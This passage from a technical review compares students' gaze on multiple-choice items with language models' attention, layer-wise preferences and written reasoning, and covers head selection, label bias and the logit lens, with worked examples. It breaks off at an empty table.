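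Other researchers collected verbal accounts that might have helped distinguish reasoning from choice. Madsen and colleagues replayed each person's eye movements and asked them to explain what they had been thinking, but compared gaze only between correct and incorrect answers. Lindner and colleagues gathered similar accounts but left them out of their paper. Tsai and colleagues had their six students think aloud, then compared successful solvers with unsuccessful ones. Kekule and colleagues found that students who watched their own recordings added little because they did not know what else to say. Verbal accounts would not settle every case, since someone who guessed correctly can invent a good reason afterwards.

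A simpler approach is to ask people whether they guessed. *Confidence Estimation in Multiple Choice Questions Using Eye Movements* reports that people spent a larger share of fixation time on the answer choices when they recalled the answer than when they guessed. Saccade frequency and average pupil size did not differ significantly. This is evidence that gaze is related to guessing, but people who recall an answer are also more likely to be right, so the difference could reflect correctness instead. To separate lucky guesses from recalled answers, the comparison would have to include only correct answers.

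Brückner and Zlatkin-Troitschanskaia (2024), in *The role of confidence in the gaze bias effect*, asked 20 trainee economics teachers to rate their confidence after each of 25 questions. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between questions, each extra second spent looking at the correct option multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.16 when confidence was low and 1.83 when it was high. Gaze and choice were therefore more closely linked in confident answers, but the model predicts only whether people chose the correct option.

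Brückner and Zlatkin-Troitschanskaia write that comparing confident and unsure correct answers supports their conclusion. The detailed comparisons they give are between confident wrong answers and other groups, however, so the size of the difference that matters here remains unknown. Confidence is also an imperfect stand-in for soundness:

- Of the 190 high-confidence answers, 41 were wrong, so people were often sure of a mistake.
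- Of the 124 low-confidence answers, 58 were correct, while blind guessing among four options would have produced about 31. Many of the unsure correct answers must have drawn on some knowledge.

In a master's thesis, Amiri (2025) tries to identify random-like responding from gaze and response times, without using the answer key. This could help find people who click through a test without trying, but it would probably miss someone who reads every option carefully, doesn't know which is right and guesses correctly.

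### Gaze as evidence about test items

A more modest use of eye tracking is to help test developers check an item's validity, meaning whether it measures the skill they intend it to measure. They can look at how groups of people read the item, even if they can't tell which individuals answered correctly by luck.

Answer options can undermine validity. Madsen, Larson and colleagues mention in *Using ScanMatch Scores to Understand Differences in Eye Movements*, a follow-up to their physics study, that some participants eliminated distractors instead of working through the problem. They planned to drop the multiple-choice format in later experiments and have people explain their answers aloud. In *Using Eye‐Tracking Data as Part of the Validity Argument for Multiple‐Choice Questions*, Yaneva, Clauser and colleagues (2021) used gaze recordings to examine how having options affects how medical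 students answer questions meant to test clinical reasoning. They treat the recordings as support for inferences about thinking, which eye tracking cannot observe directly, and as one part of a wider argument about how to interpret the scores.

Gaze might also help to find faulty test items. Lindner and colleagues suggest that it could reveal problems that scores alone would miss, such as poor wording, especially when combined with students' own accounts. *Eye-tracking reflects test item properties of multiple-choice questions* (Darici, Storck and colleagues, 2026) explores a similar use in medical tests, where developers usually judge items from the pattern of answers after the exam. For example, if many students answer a graph question correctly without looking at the graph, the developer has good reason to check whether the wording gives the answer away.

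## Measuring a model's attention to each answer option

The attention weight is the quantity inside a language model that looks most like dwell time. Both divide a limited total among the available items, so an evaluator can add up the attention on each option and calculate the correct-option and chosen-option differences in the same way as for gaze.

The single attention score for each option can depend on where the evaluator reads the attention weights, which tokens they count as part of the option, and which of the model's many heads they use.

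### Where to read, and which tokens to count

If the model answers immediately, the natural place to measure the attention weights is the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the answer letter. If it writes out its reasoning first, the evaluator can average the weights over all the reasoning tokens. This covers more of the process but includes many tokens, such as commas and articles, at which the model may not be comparing options. Positions inside the option list are a poor choice because the model has not yet processed every option there.

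The next step is to choose which tokens represent an option. The line "B. 10 m" contains a label, a full stop, the option's text and a closing newline. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these as markers of the option. The newline and the full stop after the text worked best. The label was almost useless when the prompt contained only the question, although it worked well for some heads after five worked examples. The newline probably worked better than the label because it comes after the option's text rather than before it.

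Reading only the closing token also keeps an option's length from affecting its score. If a head gives a weight of 0.02 to every token in the option list, the total weight is 0.20 for a ten-token option and 0.06 for a three-token one, although the head does not distinguish between them. Averaging over tokens corrects this, but it favors short options when the head attends to a single token. If the head puts 0.30 on an option's newline and nothing on the rest, the average is 0.10 for a three-token option and 0.03 for a ten-token one. Tulchinskii and colleagues tried averaging over the option's text and got poor results.

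An evaluator who takes measurements from the option labels should also check how the software splits them into tokens. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. For most of these models, some label formats, such as "(A)", led the software to merge the bracket and letter into one token, so "A" had no token of its own. When this happened, accuracy fell by an average of 43 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 but hardly changed in Qwen2.5-VL.

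### Which heads to use

Averaging attention over all heads is simple, but it can hide the heads that matter. Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the choice of answer letter in Olmo 7B Instruct mainly to a single head in layer 24. Suppose one of a layer's 32 heads puts 0.70 of its attention on the correct option and 0.05 on a rival, while the other 31 put 0.05 on both. The layer's average is 0.07 for the correct option and 0.05 for the rival, so the head's difference of 0.65 shrinks to 0.02 in the average.

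Tulchinskii and colleagues instead looked for the best single attention head. They counted the option each head scored highest as its answer and measured each head's accuracy on 5% of the questions. They then tested the most accurate head on the remaining 95%. The separate test matters because the best of hundreds of heads will look good on the selection questions partly by luck.

This method needs an answer key for the selection questions. Without one, an evaluator can choose heads on an artificial task, such as finding the option that repeats a given word, or use a score that Tulchinskii and colleagues calculate from unmarked questions:

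head score = (average total attention on the options' closing tokens) × (share of questions on which the head's top option is not its usual one)

The first factor raises the score of heads that attend to the options, and the second lowers the score of heads that nearly always pick the same letter. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the best heads scored near the top, but some other high-scoring heads performed badly.

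Another check is to add two options that are never correct, "I don't know" and "None of the above". With four options, a head that always picks the last one is right 25% of the time, the same as a head that guesses at random. With six options, the head that always picks the last one is almost never right, while the guessing head is right about 17% of the time. Heads that respond to the options' content usually keep their accuracy.

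### Attention that no option needs

Attention weights have to add up to 1, even when nothing in the prompt is relevant to a head. Many heads then put most of their weight on a token that carries little information, often the first one. A head might give the four options 0.06, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 and leave 0.90 on the first token. Dividing each option's weight by the options' total of 0.10 gives shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%, which are easier to compare between questions.

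The division can also magnify noise. If the options receive only 0.004 in total, one can have a 60% share without the head transferring noticeable information from it, so the total is worth reporting alongside the shares.

Image models have a similar problem, because some background patches attract attention whatever the question. One remedy is relative attention, which divides each patch's attention weight for the question by its weight for a neutral instruction, such as describing the image. A patch that gets 0.05 in both cases has a relative attention of 1, and one that rises from 0.02 to 0.06 because of the question has a relative attention of 3.

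### The attention score and the query-key score

To calculate its weights, a head first produces a list of numbers called a query for the position that receives information, and a list called a key for each position that might supply it. It then multiplies each entry in the query by the corresponding entry in a key and adds up the results. This sum, called the dot product, is large when the query and key match well.

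Tulchinskii and colleagues use this match directly. If *N* is the last position in the prompt and *t*(*i*) is the closing token of option *i*, then:

query-key score(*i*) = *q*(*N*) · *k*(*t*(*i*))

The attention score is the weight that the head actually applies:

attention score(*i*) = exp(*q*′(*N*) · *k*′(*t*(*i*)) ÷ √*d*) ÷ Σ exp(*q*′(*N*) · *k*′(*j*) ÷ √*d*), over all positions *j* up to and including *N*

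Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the dashes mark queries and keys after the model has added position information. Many models add it by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its token's position, so the match depends on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content. The query-key score leaves out this rotation.

The two scores can therefore rank the options differently. Suppose the query and the keys for options A and D are two-number vectors of length 2. If A's key points in the same direction as the query, its query-key score is 2 × 2 × cos 0° = 4. If D's key is 30° away, its score is 4 × cos 30° ≈ 3.5, so A scores higher. Now suppose the rotation adds 2° for each token of distance, and that A's closing token is 35 tokens back and D's is 5 tokens back. The angles become 70° and 40°, and the scores fall to about 1.4 for A and 3.1 for D, so D scores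 higher. Real heads use many pairs of numbers that rotate at different speeds, so the effect of distance is less regular.

Converting query-key scores to attention scores doesn't change the ranking of the options, because the exponential preserves order and all the options share the same denominator. An attention score is a share of the head's total attention, whereas a query-key score can be negative and has no fixed scale. The attention score is therefore closer to dwell time, but the query-key score may be better for identifying which option a head matches by content.

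### Separating an option from its place and label

An attention head may give more attention to whichever option comes last or follows the letter A. To cancel the effect of position, an evaluator can run the question in four orders, each time moving the last option to the top and the others down one place. If a head adds 0.10 to the attention on the last option, each option gets the extra 0.10 in one of the four runs, so all four averages rise by 0.025 and the differences between them stay the same.

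Averaging over the four orders removes position bias only if the bias is a fixed amount that does not depend on the content. The four orders also keep most neighbouring options together, so averaging doesn't remove an advantage that an option gains from following a particular other option. Using all 24 possible orders would, but it takes six times as many runs. The model may also change its answer when the order changes, so the chosen-option difference should be calculated for each run before averaging.

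An option's position and its label are separate influences, and shuffling the letters while keeping the option texts in place shows which one matters. Wiegreffe and colleagues combined four positions for the correct answer with three sets of labels (A/B/C/D, 1/2/3/4 and Q/Z/R/X), giving 12 versions of each question.

Correcting only for the order of the options is not enough. Rosenthal and colleagues rotated the options and still found large effects from labels and punctuation across 48 formats. On one benchmark, a change of format moved LLaVA-OneVision from second-last to first among seven models, a difference of nearly 50 percentage points in accuracy. Labels with their own meanings also lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL averaged about 80% on a set of image questions with capital letters as labels, but 61% with the words "key", "desk", "tree" and "sea".

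### When a head is right and the model is wrong

Tulchinskii and colleagues applied the query-key score to 24 models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. One benchmark was HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. With no worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B answered 33.5% of the questions correctly, while its best head favoured the correct option on 60.9%. This gap of 27.4 points was the largest they found on HellaSwag. On at least 27.4% of the questions, the head favoured the correct option but the model answered incorrectly.

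The head was also more consistent. When Tulchinskii and colleagues shuffled the options, the model was right in both orders on 15.8% of the questions, compared with 50.8% for the query-key score. They selected the best head separately for each order, so the 50.8% may combine results from two heads.

Results for the similar Llama 3.1 8B suggest that much of the gap comes from the model's preference for certain answer letters, so the gap may not show that the model knew the answer and failed to give it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on HellaSwag and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The label-bias correction estimates how much the model prefers each letter regardless of content and removes that preference from its answers.

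| Source of the answer | HellaSwag, no examples | HellaSwag, five examples | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own output | 38.8 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 63.7 |
| Output after label-bias correction | 63.0 | 63.7 | 62.4 | 64.1 |
| Best head, attention score | 59.5 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 62.9 |
| Best head, query-key score | 63.4 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 62.0 |

When the model was given no worked examples, correcting its label bias raised accuracy on HellaSwag almost as much as reading the answer from its best attention head. Giving it five worked examples had a similar effect. This suggests that the model mostly had trouble turning its preference into the right letter. The accuracy gap between the model's own answers and those read from its best head also disappeared in some larger models. Llama 3 70B scored 82.5% on HellaSwag with its own answers and 82.1% with those from its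 best head.

A head that favours the correct option is only evidence of a preference inside the model, which could come from a shortcut, such as a word that the question and the option share. Some of the best heads were also biased towards particular letters, and these biases partly matched the whole model's.

### The closest parallel to the eye-tracking studies

The design closest to that of the kinematics study measures a model's attention to the correct option and to the wrong ones, separately for questions it answers correctly and incorrectly. Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mind's Eye*, using a benchmark of visual puzzles that include rotating a shape, folding paper and finding the odd one out. They built many of the wrong options from specific errors, as in a concept test. For example, a wrong option might show a mirror image instead of a rotation.

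They analysed 200 items, 25 from each of eight tasks, and marked the region of the image that each option occupied. For every token in the model's written reasoning, they added up the attention on each region, then averaged over the tokens:

attention on option *k* = (1 ÷ *T*) × Σ (total weight on the patches in region *k* at reasoning token *t*), over all *T* reasoning tokens

The weights on the whole image add up to 1 at each token, so the result is a share of the attention on the image. Sinha and colleagues took the weights from the model's final layer and averaged them over all heads. They do not name the model in their description of the method.

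| Answers | Comparison | Average attention | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87 correct | Correct option and distractors | 0.24 and 0.16 | *p* < 0.001 |
| 113 wrong | Chosen option and correct option | 0.18 and 0.17 | *p* = 0.40 |

When a model answers correctly, the pattern resembles the human one. Based on these averages, the correct option in a four-option question would receive a third of the model's attention to the options. That is not far from the human figure in Lindner and colleagues' study, where students spent 37% of their time on the options looking at the one they chose.

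The model resembled students less when it answered wrongly. Students who answered the kinematics items wrongly sometimes looked longer at the average wrong option than at the correct one, and on the knowledge test they generally looked longest at the option they chose. The model gave its chosen wrong option practically the same attention as the correct one, so the human pattern was not detectable, but it was not reversed either. The data are consistent with a lead of about 0.03 for the chosen option, but not with one as large as the 0.08 on correct answers. Sinha and colleagues do not report the average attention on all distractors for wrong answers, so the correct-option difference can't be calculated for those answers.

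This result also counts against a simple version of gaze bias in the model. If attention just followed the choice, the chosen option should have received more attention on wrong answers too. Perhaps it didn't because the model's errors were closer to guesses than to misconceptions. On two of the tasks, Sinha and colleagues tested whether wrong answers clustered on the distractor most like the correct option. They found no sign of this for models (*p* = 0.44 and 0.52). Human errors did cluster on that distractor in the paper-folding task (*p* = 0.014), and less clearly in the rotation task (*p* = 0.073). If no distractor strongly attracts the model, its attention may not favour any option when it answers wrongly.

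The choice of layer and heads is another possible explanation. The heads that Tulchinskii and colleagues found most reliable in Llama 3.1 8B were in layers 12 to 21 of 32, and averaging the heads of the final layer could easily hide such a preference. Sinha and colleagues also found that when the reasoning mentioned something like "option A" or "shape", only about 18% of the attention on the image went to the regions it referred to. This could mean that the written reasoning was poorly connected to the image, as they conclude, or that the final layer is the wrong place to look for a connection.

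They also had 30 people answer items from the benchmark, but compared the participants' accuracy with the models', not their gaze with the models' attention. None of the attention studies described here recorded both gaze and attention on the same concept-test items, so the comparison between people and models uses different questions as well as different measures.

### How well attention separates right from wrong answers

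Across the 200 items, attention on the correct option correlated at 0.34 with answering correctly. The correlation rose to 0.41 when Sinha and colleagues used relative attention. For wrong answers, they still found no detectable difference in attention between the chosen option and the correct one (*p* = 0.31).

A correlation does not say directly how well a measure detects correct answers. The area under the curve does, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If attention follows a bell curve of equal width in both groups, the conversion takes three steps:

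1. The share of correct answers is *p* = 87 ÷ 200 = 0.435.
2. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is *d* = *r* ÷ √(*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*²)) = 0.34 ÷ √(0.435 × 0.565 × 0.884) ≈ 0.73.
3. The area under the curve is Φ(*d* ÷ √2) = Φ(0.52) ≈ 0.70, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

For relative attention, the same steps give a *d* of about 0.91 and an area of 0.74. The gaze difference in the kinematics study has a *d* of 0.86, which corresponds to an area of about 0.73. The first measure is the attention on the correct option and the second is a difference between options, but both separate right from wrong answers moderately well. Neither figure distinguishes correct answers based on sound reasoning from lucky ones.

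Differences between the tasks may have produced part of the correlation. Some tasks have four options and others six, and the options fill the whole image in some tasks but share it with the question in others. If the model did better on tasks whose options take up more of the image, attention on the correct option would correlate with accuracy even if the two were unrelated within each task. The comparison of 0.24 with 0.16 avoids this problem because it compares options within the same item.

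Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile:

- A correlation of 0.34 would put accuracy at about two-thirds among the quarter of items with the most attention on the correct option. Sinha and colleagues report 35.7%, which is below the 43.5% for all 200 items.
- That overall figure of 43.5% is itself surprisingly high. An evaluator can normally read attention weights only from models with open weights, and the best of those in the main results averaged about 29% over the eight tasks.

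The study is a useful template for this kind of measurement, but its correlation needs to be replicated with a named model, separate results for each task, and attention heads chosen in advance.

### A decisive head is not necessarily a correct one

The attention margin is the difference between the highest and second-highest attention among the option labels. It resembles the stricter version of the chosen-option difference, but the model may not choose the option whose label gets the most attention.

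Rosenthal and colleagues measured the margin in Qwen2.5-VL at the position that produces the answer. For each of four label sets, they listed the ten attention heads with the largest average margins, then kept the four heads that appeared on every list. They selected these heads on V\*Bench, a set of questions about high-resolution images, and also used them on A-OKVQA, which tests general knowledge about images.

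| Labels | Margin, V\*Bench | Accuracy, V\*Bench | Margin, A-OKVQA | Accuracy, A-OKVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.651 | 80.1% | 0.609 | 87.5% |
| Capital letters | 0.648 | 79.6% | 0.596 | 87.6% |
| Greek letter names | 0.620 | 76.7% | – | – |
| Numbers | 0.543 | 75.5% | 0.526 | 85.7% |
| Roman numerals | 0.499 | 74.3% | 0.509 | 86.2% |

The correlation between margin and accuracy was 0.934 on V\*Bench and 0.930 on A-OKVQA. These figures measure something different from the 0.34 in *Mind's Eye*, because each is a correlation across label sets, five in one case and four in the other. With only four points, even a correlation of 0.93 misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* ≈ 0.07). Neither correlation shows whether the margin is larger on the questions that the model gets right.

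The result suggests that the model selects some kinds of label more cleanly than others, and that this affects its score. A large margin on a single question would indicate confidence more than sound reasoning. For example, a model that confidently applied the wrong formula to the kinematics item could have a large margin in favour of 20 m.

### Choosing the content, then finding the letter

The closing newline and the label may give different readings because they belong to different stages of answering. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, studied these stages in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using 2,365 school science questions and a simple task about colours. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the winning option from each model's internal representations.

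In the middle layers, a probe could identify the winning option at the newline after the last option, before the model reached the words "Answer: (". To find out whether the probe was detecting the option's content or its letter, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the texts in place. At the newline, the probe still identified the position of the winning text but not its new letter. In the later layers, near the end of the prompt, it identified the new letter but not the position. They interpret this to mean that the model first selects an option by content and then binds it to the letter it has to produce.

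A probe can detect information that the model never uses, so Wong and colleagues also tried activation patching, which replaces part of a representation with its value from another run. They changed which letter or text was correct, then restored parts of the original run and measured what fraction of the original letter's lost score came back. If the change lowers that score from 10 to 4 and patching raises it to 7, the recovery is 0.5.

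Wong and colleagues replaced the whole representation at the closing newlines of the two affected options, matched by their text, and got recoveries of 0.70 to 1.02. This supports using the newlines to stand for the options, because it shows that they hold information that affects the answer. But when they restored only the part that the winner probe relies on, the effect appeared at the opening bracket just before the letter, and there was almost none at the newline after the last option. The early signal of the winner is readable, but they did not show that it controls the answer by itself.

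The two-stage account makes attention from the last token of the prompt harder to interpret. If the model has largely settled on an option by the end of the list, attention from the last token to that option may mainly retrieve a choice already made, much like the late looks of the students in Lindner and colleagues' study. Also measuring attention from the newline after the last option would show whether a preference was already present there, although that newline comes before the prompt to answer. Both models are small, and Wong and colleagues tested one prompt format without written reasoning, so the timing may differ in a model that works through the options before it answers.

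## Tracking the preference between options from layer to layer

Wong and colleagues' probes suggest that a model can select an option well before it produces a letter. An evaluator may therefore learn more by tracking the choice from layer to layer than by measuring attention once at the end. A 32-layer model runs through all 32 layers on easy and hard questions alike, so a single pass gives no useful measure of total thinking time. But the layer at which one option takes a lasting lead can vary. The correct answer might lead from layer 15 on one question and only from layer 29 on another, which is loosely like a student hesitating for longer.

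Research on ordinary reading gives this comparison some support. According to *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025), word predictions from early layers best match fast human measures such as gaze duration, while those from later layers better match a slower reading task. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) compared ten models with reading times for about 82,000 words. People read words more slowly when the models resolved them in later layers, even when the words were equally predictable at the final layer. But the effect was small. Adding depth improved predictions of reading time only about 2% as much as adding the final layer's word probabilities did, and the gain varied between collections of text.

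### Reading the options at each layer

A model normally converts its running representation into token scores only after the final layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after every layer:

*s*(*ℓ*, *w*) = Norm(*h*(*ℓ*)) · *u*(*w*)

Here *h*(*ℓ*) is the running representation at the last position after layer *ℓ*, Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and *u*(*w*) is the model's fixed list of numbers for token *w*. The result is the score *w* would get if the remaining layers added nothing.

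To compare the correct answer with a tempting wrong one, the evaluator takes the difference between their log-probabilities:

log-odds(*ℓ*) = log *p*(*ℓ*, correct) − log *p*(*ℓ*, wrong) = *s*(*ℓ*, correct) − *s*(*ℓ*, wrong)

The second equality holds because the shared softmax denominator cancels. A positive value means the correct answer is more probable, and at −3 the wrong answer is about 20 times as probable as the correct one.

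This works best when each option is a single token, such as a letter. For longer answers, Hu and colleagues (described below) score only the first token. That would fail on the kinematics item if the software splits numbers into digits, since 10 m and 1.25 m would both begin with "1". Adding up the log-probabilities of all the tokens avoids this problem. Using raw scores instead would wrongly favor longer options, because positive scores add up to a higher total, an error that *Steering off Course* (2025) identifies in earlier published results.

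### Change of mind and decision layer

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*, summarise the log-odds curve with two measures:

- The size of the change of mind is the largest lead that the wrong answer holds at any layer.
- The decision layer is the first layer after which the preference never reverses.

The printed formula for the decision layer takes a maximum, which would always return the last layer. An implementation should instead use the earliest layer from which the preference holds.

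Suppose a four-layer model answers the kinematics item, and its log-odds for 10 m over 20 m are −1, −3, −0.5 and +2 at layers 1 to 4. The wrong answer's largest lead is 3, at layer 2, and the correct answer moves ahead at layer 4. The change of mind is therefore 3, and the decision layer is 4.

Now suppose the log-odds are −1, −1.5, −2 and −3. The model favours 20 m throughout and gives it as its answer. The wrong answer's largest lead is again 3, and the decision layer is again 4, because Hu and colleagues set it to the last layer when a model never favours the correct answer. So a model that switched to the correct answer at the last layer and one that favoured the wrong answer throughout get the same two numbers. An evaluator should calculate these numbers separately for right and wrong answers, or measure the preference for the chosen option instead.

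### Replacing the correct answer with the chosen one

Without an answer key, the evaluator can take the score of the option the model finally chose and subtract the score of the highest-scoring alternative at each layer. This is the counterpart of the chosen-option difference for gaze. With more than two options, the evaluator should identify the highest-scoring alternative again at each layer, because the option that leads halfway through may not be the runner-up at the end.

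The curve now always ends above zero. The change of mind becomes the largest lead any rival held over the final choice, and the decision layer is the layer where that choice took the lead and kept it.

| Log-odds of 10 m over 20 m | Answer | Change of mind | Decision layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −3, −0.5, +2 | 10 m (correct) | 3 | 4 |
| −1, −1.5, −2, −3 | 20 m | 0 | 1 |
| +1, +2, −0.5, −2 | 20 m | 2 | 3 |

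This version distinguishes the first two runs, which the version with the answer key did not. But it counts both the first and third runs as changes of mind, although one model dropped a wrong answer and the other dropped the correct one. Distinguishing those two runs requires the answer key.

### Early preference for a tempting answer

The expanded version of the study, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, covers 18 language models and 2 image models in six domains. The language models range from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers, to Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers.

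| Domain | Example | Correct answer | Tempting competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | "The capital of Illinois is" | Springfield | Chicago |
| Recognising capitals | The same, with both cities named first | Springfield | Chicago |
| Classifying animals | A whale | Mammal | Fish |
| Gender bias | Someone in a given profession is a grandmother | Woman | Man |
| Syllogisms | A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | Valid | Invalid |
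| Recognising objects | A distorted picture | One of 16 categories | None |

Some items, included for comparison, had no such competitor. A salmon, for example, is a typical fish, so no other category is especially tempting. On items with a competitor, the models generally favoured the wrong answer in earlier layers before the correct one overtook it, though there were exceptions among the gender-bias and syllogism items.

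For the syllogisms, part of the reason may be that the models could hardly do the task, and a model that rarely reaches the right answer has few early mistakes to correct. In the first version of the study, the three Llama 2 models scored around chance, and they slightly preferred the wrong label when logic and belief conflicted.

All three Llama 2 models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, shared the weakness of favouring the more famous city in their middle layers. Overall, Hu and colleagues found that larger models did not always behave more like people.

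### Predicting response times and mouse paths

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model's layers contain information about human effort that its final output does not. They first predicted human behaviour from final-layer measures, such as the probability of the correct answer, then added one layer measure at a time. To predict effort, they generally used only trials that people answered correctly, so the results do not just reflect which questions people got wrong.

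This analysis used broader layer measures than the two above, including each answer's total lead across the layers. In the first example, that total is 4.5 for the wrong answer and 2 for the correct one. Other measures recorded where the correct answer gained the most.

In the expanded study, layer measures improved the prediction of human processing beyond what the final output provided. The first version gives details for Llama 2 7B:

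- When 41 people chose between two possible capitals, the layer that most boosted the correct city helped to predict response times (*F* = 12.95, *p* = 0.01). With at most 1,722 trials, this is roughly 1% of the remaining variation.
- In an existing dataset, 108 people classified animals by moving a mouse towards one of two categories. The largest improvements were for response time and the moment when the mouse accelerated most. Measures of the path's shape, such as how far it bent towards the wrong category, improved less.
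- On the syllogisms, total confidence in the correct label improved the prediction of response times when logic and belief conflicted (*p* = 0.04). With Llama 2 13B, no layer measure helped on the syllogisms.

These tests probably overstate the certainty of the results for capitals and animals. A model gives the same reading for an item every time, so there are only 42 different readings for the capitals and 19 for the animals. The regressions in the first version allowed for differences between people but not between items. For the animals, the final-layer measures and their combinations had as many as 16 coefficients, which left little variation among the 19 animals to explain. One or two unusual animals could then make a layer measure look useful.

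In the expanded study, Hu and colleagues had no human data for the gender-bias items or for the capital-city items without a competing answer. The study is therefore better evidence that models and people find some of the same items difficult than that they resolve the difficulty in the same way.

The reading-time study also suggests that recording only the decision layer loses useful information. Riccio and Maturo found that the layer at which the top prediction settled did not improve their predictions of reading time. Their successful measure was the average depth of all the changes across the layers, weighted by the size of each change. An evaluator should therefore keep the whole curve as well as the decision layer.

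### Whether late decisions mean wrong answers

If hesitation were a sign of weak reasoning, wrong answers would settle in later layers than correct ones. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this with five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*. They measured the layer at which the model's final answer took the lead and kept it, so they needed the answer key only to mark those answers right or wrong afterwards.

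Right and wrong answers settled at similar layers. Kim and colleagues list 85 correlations between late settling and error. Of these, 81 are positive, but 58 are below 0.3 and the highest is 0.48. (They give somewhat different shares in the text, 97% positive and 80% below 0.3.) If half the answers are right, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an area under the curve of about 0.67, close to the 0.70 for attention in *Mind's Eye*, so the decision layer is a weak sign of error.

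Late settling can also go with better answers. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning on difficult mathematics and science questions. They measured the share of written tokens whose predictions came close to their final form only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Responses with a larger share tended to be more accurate. The correlation averaged 0.69 across 32 combinations of model and benchmark and was positive in 30 of them. They calculated these correlations from the average accuracy of five groups of responses, which usually gives much higher values than comparing individual responses.

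The two results are compatible because the meaning of a late decision depends on which token is measured. Kim and colleagues measured a single answer letter, while Chen and colleagues measured a whole reasoning trace. In an example from Chen and colleagues, words such as "and" settled early, and the results after plus and equals signs settled late. A response with many late-settling tokens may simply contain more calculation and less filler.

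### Conflict or successful correction

An early lead for a distractor that the model later overturns could be a sign of trouble or of good reasoning. On the kinematics item, log-odds of −1, −3, −0.5 and +2 could arise in at least three ways:

- The model first applies the formula for constant velocity, then takes account of the slope and corrects itself.
- The option 20 m happens to be labelled A, and the middle layers favour A whatever it contains.
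- The model leans towards 20 m, but a shortcut in the later layers, such as a preference for round numbers, gives 10 m.

Only the first is sound reasoning. Penalising every change in preference would mark it down, much as penalising looks at the crossing point would mark down Speirs and Sandlin's successful students. A curve that favours 10 m from the start is no better evidence of sound reasoning, since a model that had memorised the question during training could produce it too.

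Moving the option "20 m" from A to another letter shows whether the early preference is for the content or only for the letter A. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found this kind of bias on MMLU, where the leading option kept changing from layer to layer and A had some advantage in the middle layers.

Hu and colleagues' study cannot settle which interpretation is right. Most of its tasks involve recalling a fact or recognising a category, and the Llama 2 models performed around chance on the syllogisms, which require more reasoning.

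### How reliable the layer readings are

The logit lens decodes middle layers as if they represented information in the same form as the last one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, show that this can fail badly. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last input token. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others until very near the end. An apparent shift in preference between layers can therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

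Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer that brings the layer's reading as close as possible to the model's final output. The correction is trained without an answer key, so it cannot learn the right answers from one. The tuned lens greatly reduced the bias, but Riccio and Maturo report that a later revision of the paper describes the released lenses as severely undertrained.

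The choice of lens does not always matter. Hu and colleagues obtained similar predictions of human behaviour with both lenses, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that the two agreed at least 99.2% of the time on whether a layer favoured the correct answer. But the logit lens agreed only about 75% of the time with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a representation into another prompt and has the model decode it. In almost all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not. If that holds more widely, the logit lens will tend to place decisions at too late a layer.

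Gupta and colleagues found that models bring the valid options to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of their layers and choose between them in the second half. They confirmed this without a lens by replacing a representation from an MMLU question with one from a sentiment task. The model still answered with one of the four letters after an early replacement, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. An evaluator should start measuring changes of mind only after all four letters have reached the top ranks, because an earlier lead for B over C is weak evidence of the model's choice.

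Even an accurate reading shows only that information is present. According to *PatchLens* (2026), later layers may overwrite it, and information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. If, as Wong and colleagues propose, the model first chooses an answer and then connects it to a letter, a lens that reads letters at the last position may show when the model makes that connection and miss an earlier choice between 10 m and 20 m.

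## Counting the written reasoning spent on each option

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, an evaluator doesn't need a lens to see which option it is working on. On the kinematics item, the text usually shows whether the model is working on 20 m or 10 m at a given point. Like dwell time, the amount of text on an option adds up as the model works on it, and grows again if the model returns to it later.

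### Dividing a trace among the options

The count takes four steps:

1. Split the trace into sentences.
2. Assign each sentence to the option it deals with, or to none. A sentence can deal with an option without naming it, as "speed times time" does with 20 m.
3. Add up the tokens for each option, keeping the first unbroken stretch on an option apart from later returns to it.
4. Stop the trace after each sentence, make the model answer at once and record the letter, which is its provisional answer.

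The evaluator should settle the rules for step 2 before seeing which answers were right, and a second person should code some of the traces independently.

The table applies the steps to an invented trace for the kinematics item, with the options labelled A (20 m), B (10 m), C (5.0 m), D (1.25 m) and E (0.8 m). It counts words because the number of tokens in a sentence varies by model. The model in this example would have answered A if asked before it wrote any reasoning.

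| Sentence | Option | Words | Provisional answer |
|---|---|---|---|
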